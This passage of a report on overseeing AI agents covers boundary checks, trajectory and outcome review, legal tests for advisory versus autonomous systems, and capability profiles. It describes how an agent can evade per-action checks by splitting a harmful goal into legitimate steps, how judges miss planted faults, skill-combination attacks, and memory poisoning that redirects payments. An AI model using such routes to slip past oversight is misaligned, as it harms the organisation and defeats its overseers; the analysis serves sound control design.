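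Payment splitting shows the gap most clearly. If a company requires evidence of an order, a delivery and a correct account for every payment, the control program releases all twelve instalments, because all three statements are true for each one. If the company requires evidence only for payments of 1,000 or more, the program never examines the instalments, because each is below that amount. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that his model doesn't stop an agent that breaks a harmful goal into individually legitimate steps.

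His model can be extended to handle this case. The control program issues a signed receipt for each completed action, and a later action can require an earlier receipt as evidence. The company could also have the ledger certify how much it has already paid on the invoice. The check would then reject the second instalment, but only because the check now includes part of the trajectory. Similarly, US law makes it a crime to split cash deposits to avoid a reporting threshold, and requires banks to report suspicious patterns as well as large single transactions.

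Harm that crosses institutions is harder to catch because no single ledger records all of it. Suppose a supplier borrows from two lenders against the same invoice for 10,800. Each lender asks the company whether the invoice is genuine and unpaid, and each receives a true answer, newly signed for that loan. The identifier stops either answer from being used as evidence for the other loan, but it doesn't show either lender that the other loan exists. A shared register could show them both loans, but someone would have to maintain it and competing lenders would have to agree to disclose their loans to it.

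The scheme also depends on accurate sources. A signature proves who made a statement but not that it is true, so a false account in the supplier record would pass. A fact can also change between the check and the payment. Salfeld-Nebgen describes a working prototype but doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. He doesn't present the boundary check as sufficient by itself, and also recommends monitoring an agent's other activity and having people review unusual patterns.

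### Correct outcomes and incomplete repairs

In outcome review, the reviewer observes what happened instead of predicting what an action will do. At the end of the month, the accounts show that the company has paid the invoice for 10,800 and can't cover its wages, even if every request looked harmless. The reviewer also examines one result instead of thousands of steps.

However, an agent can reach a correct result by a faulty method. The fly the agent chose to represent the group happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the numbers fell within the lab's tolerance and would have passed a check of the output. The team discovered the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had reached its answer.

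Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured this weakness with 400 runs of a simulated customer support desk, some with planted faults. A judge's score was its alarm rate on the faulty runs minus its alarm rate on clean versions of the same runs. A score of 1 means the judge flagged every faulty run and no clean ones, and 0 means it flagged both at the same rate.

For faults that left the final reply unchanged, a judge model that saw only the outcome had to score 0, because it received the same text with or without the fault. The same model scored 1 on these faults when told to check every step, and it raised no alarms on 100 clean runs. When it could see every step but was told to judge only the reply, it scored 0.69. The company's instructions to a reviewer therefore matter, as well as what the reviewer can see.

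The step-checking judge also missed some planted faults that added an invented promise to the customer. It caught one of the four promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. Reviewers who check the steps therefore still need to read the result.

Auditing an agent's steps afterwards can take longer than the task itself. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words.

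For the credit system, the company can review many outcomes together. It could check whether customers who complained had their time to pay reduced more often than other customers with the same payment record. A clear difference would reveal a pattern even though nobody could explain any single decision. The company would need many similar customers to rule out chance, and some of them would already have been harmed.

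Finding a bad outcome helps only if someone can repair it. Shi and DiFranzo advise companies to decide in advance whether each type of action can be undone, paused or compensated for, and to require stronger checks where none of these is possible. They judge a repair by whether it addresses the consequence, since restoring a deleted file doesn't retract a copy that someone has already published. OpenAI's long-running model posted its results as an entry in a public contest. The company quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

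### One mistaken payment in seven stages

Shi and DiFranzo also propose a test that follows one action from authorisation to final remedy. Suppose the accounts-payable agent pays a genuine invoice for 4,200 into the fraudulent account recorded in its March note, and two weeks later the supplier asks where its money is.

1. *Permission*: who authorised what, and for how long? A manager ordered the goods and the company lets the agent request payments, but nobody entitled to change the supplier's account approved the new one.
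2. *Action*: which change carried the consequence? The transfer did. The March note moved no money, so an investigator who looks only for the decisive action may overlook it.
3. *Trace*: what evidence connects the request to the effect, and who can see it? The log contains the invoice, the clerk's approval and the transfer. Unless it also links the account number to the note and the email, the investigation will probably end with the clerk.
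4. *Checkpoint*: where could someone still have stopped the payment? The clerk saw the form in time, but the form didn't show where the account number came from.
5. *Validation*: what independent evidence did the reviewer use? The purchase order confirmed the goods and the price, but the account number came only from the agent's own note. A phone call to the supplier would have been independent.
6. *Recovery*: what can the company undo, and by when? It could have cancelled the payment before it left. Now it can ask the bank to recover the money, which may already be gone.
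7. *Contestation*: who can challenge the payment, and who has to respond? The supplier never used the agent and can't see its log. It needs a reference number, a named person who must review the case and a way to get paid.

The last stage, contestation, concerns whether the person who suffered the harm can get someone to repair it. The six assumptions leave this out, because correction concerns only whether anyone can repair the harm.

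Shi and DiFranzo looked for these stages and related controls in 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Forty of the 63 documents clearly described the agent's tools, and 37 clearly described its monitoring or activity records. Six clearly described where a checkpoint occurs, four an independent validator, two recovery and one contestation. One person coded the documents, and the sample favoured detailed ones. The counts cover only what the documents disclose, so some systems may have better controls than those described.

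### What each kind of review restores

A company can combine these reviews, and some of them depend on each other. For example, reviewing evidence at the boundary gives no protection if the agent can reach the bank another way.

| Object of review | What it restores | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Attention and locality, if the agent keeps to the plan | Exposure and legibility of later steps | Writing a precise plan and approving every change to it |
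| Trajectory | Locality, for harm that the record of the run reveals | Correction of steps that take effect before the alarm | More computing (about 20% at OpenAI), delays and false alarms |
| Permissions | Exposure, and attention while the agent works | Locality, and authority for each use | Legitimate work that the limits block |
| Boundary | Legibility, authority, attention and correction, for the actions it covers | Exposure without strict permissions, and locality without a shared history | Delay, and reliable sources of evidence that someone has to maintain |
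| Outcome with repair | Legibility of effects, and locality for harm that accumulates | Exposure, and correction where no repair is possible | Reading long records, and losses before anyone notices |

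## The line between advisory and autonomous systems

A company that only takes advice from an AI system seems to need few of these reviews, because nothing happens until a person acts on the advice. A system is advisory if a person decides whether each output takes effect, and autonomous if outputs take effect without that decision. The accounts-payable assistant was advisory while the clerk had to press "pay" for every form. It became autonomous for payments below 1,000 when the company let it make those without the clerk.

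Governance built for advice focuses on the quality of the output. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, it usually asks whether the recommendation is accurate, whether it is fair and who reviewed it. For example, the company could compare 500 completed payment forms with their invoices and count the wrong account numbers. This test is sensible if a clerk then decides on each form. It doesn't cover what an agent can reach, who can stop it or whether anyone can undo what it does, which matter once the agent acts by itself. Which checks are needed therefore depends on whether the person really decides, and that can be hard to establish.

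### Advice that people almost always follow

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, as refusing a loan might. Organisations may make such decisions only in limited cases, for example with the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" had long caused concern, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. For example, if a bank employee has to confirm each loan refusal, it may be unclear whether a person has made the decision.

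In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when starting, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and passes the scores to lenders. Its scores look like advice because SCHUFA doesn't grant or refuse loans itself.

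Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two reasons for the ruling. The first is that the German court that referred the case had reported that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The second is that the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, an applicant could ask only the bank, which might know the score but not how SCHUFA had calculated it.

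Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the bank made no difference because employees followed the scores so consistently. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that the ruling places duties on the credit agency as well as the lender. The ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, this prohibition applies even if the person never objects. The Court did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. Michalsons explains that the Court sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to determine whether German law provides an exemption.

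How often people follow advice can be a misleading measure of who decides, because the same score can be close to a decision when it is low and only advice when it is high. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them with a low score, and refuses 97 of those 100. Of the other 900 applicants, it lends to 600 and turns down 300 for reasons of its own, such as an unstable income. The bank departs from the score in 303 of 1,000 cases, which looks like independent judgement, but it refuses almost every applicant with a low score.

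As with permission prompts, a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that people have stopped thinking. The bank could test this by giving employees past applications, some without a score and some with an altered one. If the employees' decisions change with the altered scores, the scores largely determine the result.

The company's credit system raises the same problem. If the clerk accepts every change of terms it recommends, the system in effect sets the terms. Article 22 protects individuals, not companies, so it could apply only to customers such as a self-employed decorator, and only if losing the thirty days they had to pay counts as a significant effect.

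### What counts as human involvement

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, meaning the use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

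LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, advises that human review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. A review in which a bank employee confirms a low score in two seconds, with no power to change the result, would presumably not meet this standard.

The Act also changes the rules for decisions that count as solely automated. The IPKat's *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK’s new automated decision-making rules* describes the old article as a near-total ban on significant decisions of this kind. The new rules allow most of them if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A briefing to the UK Parliament on the bill objected that having a human in the loop, though not a complete solution,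 was working as a safeguard.

The European Commission proposed rewriting the EU text in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the text has not changed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. One of those exceptions covers decisions necessary for a contract. The Commission wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" even if a person could have made it, which would make the exception much easier to use.

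By May 2026, a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, had restored the wording about a "right not to be subject" to such decisions. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reports that the draft moved the point about necessity to a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. For now, the SCHUFA ruling applies to the text the Court interpreted.

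### Advice whose basis the user cannot review

US medical law draws a line between two kinds of advice. Some software that advises doctors is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, and some is not. Congress set the test in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies it. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and is not binding. Software escapes device regulation if it meets four criteria:

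1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

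Opacity can make software fail the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which data the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and what information is missing for the patient. The recommendation applies even if the method is complex or a trade secret. A doctor might learn from this explanation that the developer never tested the software on patients over eighty.

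The doctor still wouldn't know why the software chose a particular drug for a particular patient. The FDA adds that it helps if doctors can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. This is easy to show if the software matches a patient to a published guideline, but hard with a language model, because the reasons it writes may not be the ones behind its recommendation.

Time pressure can have the same effect. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendation. In one FDA example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would remain a focus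 of the agency's oversight.

The boundary is still vague. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not clarified when a decision is "time critical", and The National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care settings.

Software that fails this test is still advisory, because the doctor decides on the treatment, but the doctor can't properly check its advice. The FDA's test depends on what the developer intends doctors to be able to do, whereas the SCHUFA ruling depended on what the bank actually did. If doctors could review every recommendation but never did, the software could pass the FDA's test while deciding most treatments in practice. Software intended to give recommendations to patients instead of doctors is a device, however clearly it explains them.

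### An agent that asks before every action

An agent that waits for approval before every action is advisory in form, because each request is only a recommendation until someone accepts it. But the evidence that people approve requests out of habit, including the testers who let through about six in seven dangerous commands, suggests that their decision is often only a formality.

The UK Act contains two tests for automated decisions, and they could classify the same agent differently when a person has to approve its actions. Under the general test, a decision is entirely automated unless a person is meaningfully involved. For the intelligence services, it is entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. An approval prompt provides that opportunity even if the person clicks without reading. Both tests concern decisions about individuals,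 but a company has to choose between the same standards when it judges how much oversight its own approval prompts provide.

Whether an agent is advisory or autonomous also depends on what happens when nobody answers its requests. Suppose the harness pays every invoice that the clerk has not rejected by five o'clock. The clerk can reject each payment, but if the clerk is ill, the payments go out anyway. The agent is autonomous because its payments take effect without a person's decision. If unanswered requests expire at five instead, nothing is paid without the clerk's approval, though the clerk may still approve payments without reading the forms.

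According to the commentary on Mondaq, people who approve outputs without the time, context or expertise to evaluate them are not in the loop. By that standard, a single agent can be advisory for one request and autonomous for the next, even if the clerk presses the same button to approve both. The clerk knows the suppliers and can decide whether to pay invoice 417. But the clerk can't read code, so when the agent asks to run its "reconcile" script, the clerk's approval provides almost no oversight, and the agent has in effect decided what happens to the ledger.

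### An adviser that decides what its user sees

Suppose the company gives its purchasing manager an AI adviser that can search for suppliers and remember earlier conversations, but can't order anything. The manager asks it for packaging firms. It finds forty and shows the manager three, with a short comparison. The manager thinks carefully and chooses one.

The manager made a real choice among the three firms, but no person decided to leave out the other thirty-seven. Those firms have no chance of an order unless the manager looks beyond the three. Memory can make the exclusion last. If the advisory system saved a note in March that one firm delivers late, it might leave that firm out for years without ever asking the manager to approve the exclusion.

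The FDA describes a similar danger in medicine, where automation bias can lead doctors to follow bad advice, but also to miss something because the software did not prompt them. The agency therefore wants recommendations to rest on inputs that don't omit material information. Reading a recommendation more carefully doesn't reveal such omissions, because a good comparison of three firms doesn't show that a better fourth one exists.

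Not every adviser that leaves out information should be called autonomous. Search engines and human assistants leave out most of what they find, and the category would otherwise include almost any program that ranks or summarises. A more practical test is whether the user can easily find what is missing and has any reason to look. A new manager might not notice that the largest packaging firm was missing, though an experienced one would.

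The adviser could also list the firms it left out, with a reason for each. A list of forty firms would fit on a page, but nobody would read a list of ten thousand search results. The company would then have to test the adviser's selections separately, for example by checking whether the adviser finds firms the company already knows are good.

### What the labels leave out

The labels "advisory" and "autonomous" apply to a decision within a particular workflow, not to a piece of software. A credit score is effectively the decision at a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but it is advice at a bank that treats it as one fact among many. The credit agency's legal duties then depend on how its customers use the score, which the agency may not be able to observe. A company might also have a manager study every recommended change for its large customers but apply the changes for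 small ones automatically.

Even a correct label doesn't show which of the six assumptions hold, and neither does a finer scale of autonomy if it measures only how much a person takes part. The table compares five systems.

| System | Label | Assumptions that hold | Assumptions in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice assistant whose forms the clerk checks | Advisory | All six | None |
| Credit system whose changes the clerk confirms | Advisory in form | Exposure and legibility | Locality, because a fair term depends on how the system treats other customers |
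| Agent that asks before each script | Advisory in form | Exposure of the request | Legibility and attention |
| Purchasing adviser that shows three firms | Advisory | Authority for the order | Exposure of what it leaves out |
| Program that files invoices in folders overnight | Autonomous | Legibility, locality, authority and correction | Exposure, because it acts before anyone looks |

The filing program is the only one of the five that is plainly autonomous, but it poses less risk to the company than the credit system. Someone can correct a misfiled invoice the next morning. Asking the clerk to approve each filing would take attention away from the payments.

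### The case for a simple line

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer a simple legal rule, such as "a system is advisory if a person must approve each output before it takes effect". A firm can apply that rule from the design alone, and a regulator can check it quickly. By contrast, a firm can tell whether lenders "draw strongly" on a score only after they have used it for a while, and the data showing this may belong to someone else. A small firm may abandon a useful product if it can't predict how the law will classify it. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* welcomes the FDA's 2026 guidance because it gives developers clearer and more predictable boundaries.

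Barczentewicz also considers who should draw the line, and criticises the Council's May draft for letting the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national privacy regulators, decide questions that the law could settle. The draft would have the board specify criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22, and courts generally don't review the board's guidelines. He argues from the position of a research centre that had urged lawmakers to adopt several of the Commission's reforms, but his point about courts holds whatever one thinks of those reforms.

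Unpredictable rules do cause real problems, but the simple rule would be wrong most often about the systems with the weakest review. A firm that wants lighter regulation can add an "approve" button, and the button is least of a burden where people press it without thinking.

A numerical threshold has problems of its own. If the law treated advice as a decision once people followed it in 95% of cases, a very accurate system would cross the threshold because its advice was usually right. A firm could also stay below the threshold by having employees overturn a few unimportant recommendations.

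The simple rule is much more reliable for identifying autonomous systems than advisory ones. If nobody has to approve an output before it takes effect, the system is autonomous, and the firm knows this from the design. Required approval alone shouldn't be enough to make a system advisory. The firm should also have to show that reviewers can judge the outputs and change the result when an output is wrong. UK ministers could use their power to make regulations to set clear rules of this kind for common cases such as credit checks, but they could also use it to declare that a token click counts as meaningful human involvement.

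The accounts-payable company could meet this standard for payments if the clerk reliably catches planted invoices. To meet it for the "reconcile" script, the company would need a reviewer who can read code. Otherwise, it would have to treat the script as autonomous.

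## Capability profiles: what a system can do and what it may do

A capability profile describes a system along several dimensions, such as its tools and its memory, together with its permissions in one deployment. For the "reconcile" script, it would record whether the script can reach the bank, how much money it could move and whether anyone could reverse the result. The company can't learn these facts from the label "autonomous", which means only that nobody really decides whether the script's changes take effect.

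### Four notions that people often merge

Capability is what a system can do, and permission is what a given deployment lets it do. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person deciding. Risk is how likely the system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be.

Writers often treat autonomy and capability as the same thing. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can complete reliably, which is a measure of capability. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

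Suppose the accounts-payable agent can request payments and the clerk approves each one. Any of the four can change while the other three stay the same.

- *Capability*: the company switches to a model that can read handwriting, but all its invoices are typed.
- *Permission*: the company lets the agent request payments in Norwegian kroner, which it was always able to do. The clerk still approves each request, and the company has no Norwegian suppliers yet.
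- *Autonomy*: the clerk stops approving transfers between the company's own two accounts. The agent was already allowed to request them, and the money stays in the company.
- *Risk*: the company moves its wage money into the account the agent pays from. A wrong payment could now leave staff unpaid, although nothing about the agent has changed.

In these examples, most changes to the first three also change the risk, which is unusual. A rating on one scale is a poor guide to the ratings on the others. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) appeared to be only at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5, yet they sent email, ran shell commands and managed files. They ranked low because they couldn't reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence, which makes these broad permissions more dangerous.

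### Agentic profiles

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates a system on four scales to help policymakers, developers and the public match rules to different kinds of agent. Efficacy, the least familiar scale, combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. The efficacy column below gives one example for each level.

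| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task |
| 1 | One automated task | Small effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as one game |
| 2 | Several tasks, with a person ready to take over | Small effects through people | One goal, through a longer sequence | A family of related tasks |
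| 3 | Most tasks, with a person's input on critical points | Small effects on the physical world | Divides a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Substantial effects on the physical world | Balances and orders many subgoals | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | Near-full control of a physical environment | Generates its own goals | All human cognitive tasks |

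AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get a 3 for autonomy. AlphaGo gets a 1 for efficacy because it can affect only a game, while Claude gets a 3. A rule based on autonomy alone would treat the two systems the same. Waymo's self-driving car scores 2 for generality and 4 on everything else.

The scales fit the accounts-payable agent less well. The efficacy scale separates simulated environments, physical ones and "mediated" ones, where a system affects the world only through people. A bank transfer that the agent makes by itself fits none of these, because it is real, involves no person and moves no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the framework preliminary and say that researchers still have to select and validate ways to measure each dimension. They assigned the example ratings themselves and do not report that any regulator or company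 has used the profiles.

### Levels defined by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) wrote *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* for developers deciding how much an agent should do alone. They name each level after the user's role.

1. *Operator*: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. *Collaborator*: both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
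3. *Consultant*: the agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise.
4. *Approver*: the agent turns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs approval.
5. *Observer*: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

To show that autonomy is a design choice, they describe one imaginary agent at all five levels of autonomy. At each level it has the same model and tools, and the same request to research the economic effects of generative AI. At level 1 it suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report. An agent with few capabilities can also have high autonomy. For example, an agent that can use only a calculator may run all day unsupervised.

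An agent that stops only to get approval for consequential actions is at level 4, close to the top of the scale. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep the user from approving actions without reviewing them. If the user approves everything, the agent operates much as it would at level 5.

They also propose a test in which an agent first works alone, then gets more help from a standby user each round until it reaches a set success rate. They report no results from the test, and it could confuse autonomy with capability, since an agent may fail the first round either because it is designed to wait for approval or because it isn't capable enough. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to sort a company's own agents by risk, but this doesn't show that a higher level predicts more harm.

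### Singapore's risk and capability framework

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built its Agentic Risk and Capability framework for central teams that must review many agents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) explains how it works. Reviewers list a system's components (model, tools, instructions and memory), its design (how agents connect, what each may access and who monitors them) and its capabilities. The framework does not rank systems by level of autonomy.

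The framework lists thirteen capabilities in three groups: cognitive (such as planning and delegation), interaction (such as business transactions and computer use) and operational (such as running code). A register links every element to known risks, and every risk to technical controls. Reviewers score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, then set aside those below the organisation's thresholds. Controls for the remaining risks have three levels. Level 0 controls are mandatory, teams should adopt or adapt level 1 controls, and level 2 controls are recommended for high-risk systems.

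In one worked example, an imaginary research agent with three capabilities has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the thresholds and lead to 17 controls. An imaginary coding agent with seven capabilities has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 pass. Part of the gap between 10 and 25 arises because the coding agent's company uses a more cautious threshold.

Some of these capabilities include permission or autonomy. "Official communication", for example, means publishing on an organisation's behalf without human oversight. If a company makes an agent wait for approval before it publishes, the agent loses this capability, even though its model and tools are the same. Defining capabilities this way is convenient for assigning controls, but it makes it hard to tell which of the four notions has changed.

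*ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a program that applies the framework and a small pilot in which GovTech staff used it to assess real systems. Participants rated the program 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy, and all said it took less than half as long as a manual assessment. One found that it had missed a capability of his system. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, and the pilot measured their opinions, not whether the recommended controls prevented harm. Singapore's national guidance refers organisations to the framework for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

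### Capability and permitted autonomy rated separately

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed a scheme with two scales for internal reviews at the oil company ExxonMobil.

| Level | Capability (C) | Permitted autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns simple results | Acts only when a person calls it, on one task |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Advises, while people carry out every action |
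| 3 | Plans and uses tools on a task that a person defines | Acts under supervision, with approval, a way back or another safeguard |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Acts within goals and limits that people set beforehand, perhaps irreversibly |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation and adapts | Makes decisions within policies, without human intervention |

Reviewers first rate a system's capability, which limits the level at which it may operate. A C4 system, for example, may operate at A4 at most. Reviewers then consider the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions and who is accountable, and choose a lower level if the risk is too high. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

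ExxonMobil has used the scheme on two deployed systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It rates C4, but the company holds it at A3 because a badly run repair job can corrupt other data. The company could restrict it further, to A2, without rating its capability again. The other system helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but may only advise, because a wrong equipment choice can't be undone once the equipment is in a well.

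These cases show that reviewers can apply the scales, but not that the scheme reduces harm or that two reviewers would choose the same level. The researchers leave both questions to future work.

Two features of the scheme make oversight harder to judge. A3 covers both an agent that waits for approval and one that acts first if someone can undo the action, but only the first satisfies exposure. The ceiling also fits simple automation badly, because a program that files invoices overnight might rate only C1 and so be barred from working unless someone called it.

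The labels differ between schemes too. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), A3 means a system carries out consequential actions by itself within set bounds. A company that buys an "A3" agent should ask which scheme the seller used.

### A profile for action-level oversight

To predict where approving actions one by one will fail, a profile needs to record the system's permissions and the five features that make the six assumptions less reliable: tool use, planning, memory, delegation and opacity.

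| Part of the profile | What to record | Assumption most at risk | Others at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Whether each tool is read-only, fixed or general, and what it can reach | Legibility | Exposure, correction |
| Planning | How many steps the agent chooses before it must stop | Locality | Exposure, attention |
| Memory | What persists, for how long and who can influence it | Locality | Authority, exposure |
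| Delegation | Which agents can give work to which, and with what authority | Authority | Locality |
| Opacity | Which decisions a reviewer can't check without knowing the reason | Locality | Correction |
| Permissions | Which actions take effect without a person, and up to what limit | Exposure | Depends on the features above |

The table shows possible failures, and a system's permissions determine which of them matter in a particular deployment. For example, a code interpreter can make a payment nobody sees only if it can connect to the bank. Permissions are also easier to check than a level from 1 to 5, because a company can try to send a payment above the limit and see whether the harness refuses it.

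### Four versions of the accounts-payable system

The first version answers questions such as "Have we paid invoice 417?" It can search the ledger but can't change it or reach the network. It keeps no notes and works alone. A wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it. Anyone can check what an answer says against the ledger, but that may not reveal what it leaves out, such as one of ten overdue invoices.

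The second version is the original assistant, which drafts payment forms for the clerk and has no memory or subagents.

The third version plans a month of payments and makes those below 1,000 by itself. The harness pays only accounts in the supplier record, requires a purchase order, caps each supplier's monthly total, and keeps the daily total below 5,000. The agent has no code interpreter and keeps no notes. Exposure fails here by design and within a known limit. If the clerk reads the list of payments each morning, the agent can misdirect just under 5,000 before anyone notices, or just under 15,000 over a weekend.

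The fourth version runs the whole function. An orchestrator plans the work and divides it among subagents that write to suppliers, run scripts on the live ledger and make payments. The agents share notes from earlier months and may update supplier accounts.

| Assumption | Answers questions | Drafts payments | Pays within a limit | Runs the whole function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Holds, except for omissions | Holds | Fails for small payments | Fails |
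| Legibility | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails for scripts |
| Locality | Holds | Holds if the screen shows what the company has already paid | Holds only for patterns the totals catch | Fails |
| Authority | Holds | Holds | Holds for payments with a genuine order | Fails when notes or subagents add instructions |
| Attention | Holds if users check important answers | Holds if the clerk catches planted invoices | Holds for the larger payments, if the clerk has time for them | Fails, because there are too many actions |
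| Correction | Holds until someone acts on an answer | Holds until a payment leaves | Holds until a payment leaves | Holds for the ledger if there is a backup, but often not for payments |

A single rating for "the accounts-payable system" would be wrong for at least three of these. Even one version may need several ratings. Nine developers of the model ZGCM-1 rated how independently AI worked in 11 parts of their own research (*ZGCM-1*, 2026). The team's final levels ranged from 2 for designing the model's architecture to 4 for running experiments.

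### Why combinations matter more than totals

A company could score each feature and add up the scores. *Recursive Governance* (2026) does something similar with tools. It weights each tool according to which of four severity classes it belongs to, and limits how much the total can contribute. Khoo and colleagues also reason that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier.

A plain sum gives memory the same number of points in every system, but no single number can be right for all of them. Suppose the version that answers questions begins to keep notes, and one note contains a fraudster's bank account number. Someone who asks for the supplier's account number gets a wrong answer, but can check it against the supplier record before paying. If the version that pays within a limit keeps the same note, and the company lets it take account numbers from its notes, it sends 900 to the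 fraudster and no person sees the payment.

Memory is therefore fairly low-risk in a system without tools, even one that is opaque and plans well. A bad note in memory can still bias what a purchasing adviser recommends, but the recommendation has no effect unless a person acts on it.

Combining a code interpreter with delegation is much worse, although it is only two features, because each removes the check that would have made up for the other. When a reviewer can't tell what a script will do, it helps to know that a competent person ordered that exact script and will answer for it. If the reviewer doesn't know who ordered a payment, they can still compare the amount and payee on the form with a purchase order. When one subagent runs a script because another told it to, the reviewer can't use either check.

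*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested pairs of reusable agent skills in which the first skill exposed a specific target and the second could act on it. Attacks never succeeded with the first skill alone and succeeded 1.4% of the time on average with the second alone. With both skills, they succeeded more than 90% of the time on DeepSeek-V4, but less often on some other models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

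In the ExxonMobil data system, for example, each subagent rates C3, but together they find a gap, diagnose it and start the repair, so the combined system rates C4. Its reviewers therefore rate it as a whole.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) turns this idea into a list of ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network. It draws on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Exposure to untrusted content depends on what the agent reads in use, so a list of its abilities wouldn't include it.

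Such lists, however, can flag far too much. Any agent that answers customers' emails from company files can both read files and send messages. The number of combinations also grows quickly, and Singapore's thirteen capabilities already make 78 pairs. Khoo and colleagues leave "combinatorial risks" to a final check for danger that remains after the controls are applied. A total may be good enough to decide which of several hundred agents to review first, but reviewers then have to examine what each feature lets the others do.

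### Keeping a profile accurate

One objection to profiles is that a single new tool can make them wrong. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that profiles change and recommend regular reappraisal. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify an agent's maximum level of autonomy. They say a new tool could invalidate the certificate.

Khoo and colleagues avoid some of this work by describing capabilities instead of products, so replacing one search service with another changes nothing. Singapore's government plans controls that work in a similar way. Malay Mail (2026) reports that the controls will stay in place when agencies add or replace outside AI tools, and can block functions such as deleting files or emailing outsiders.

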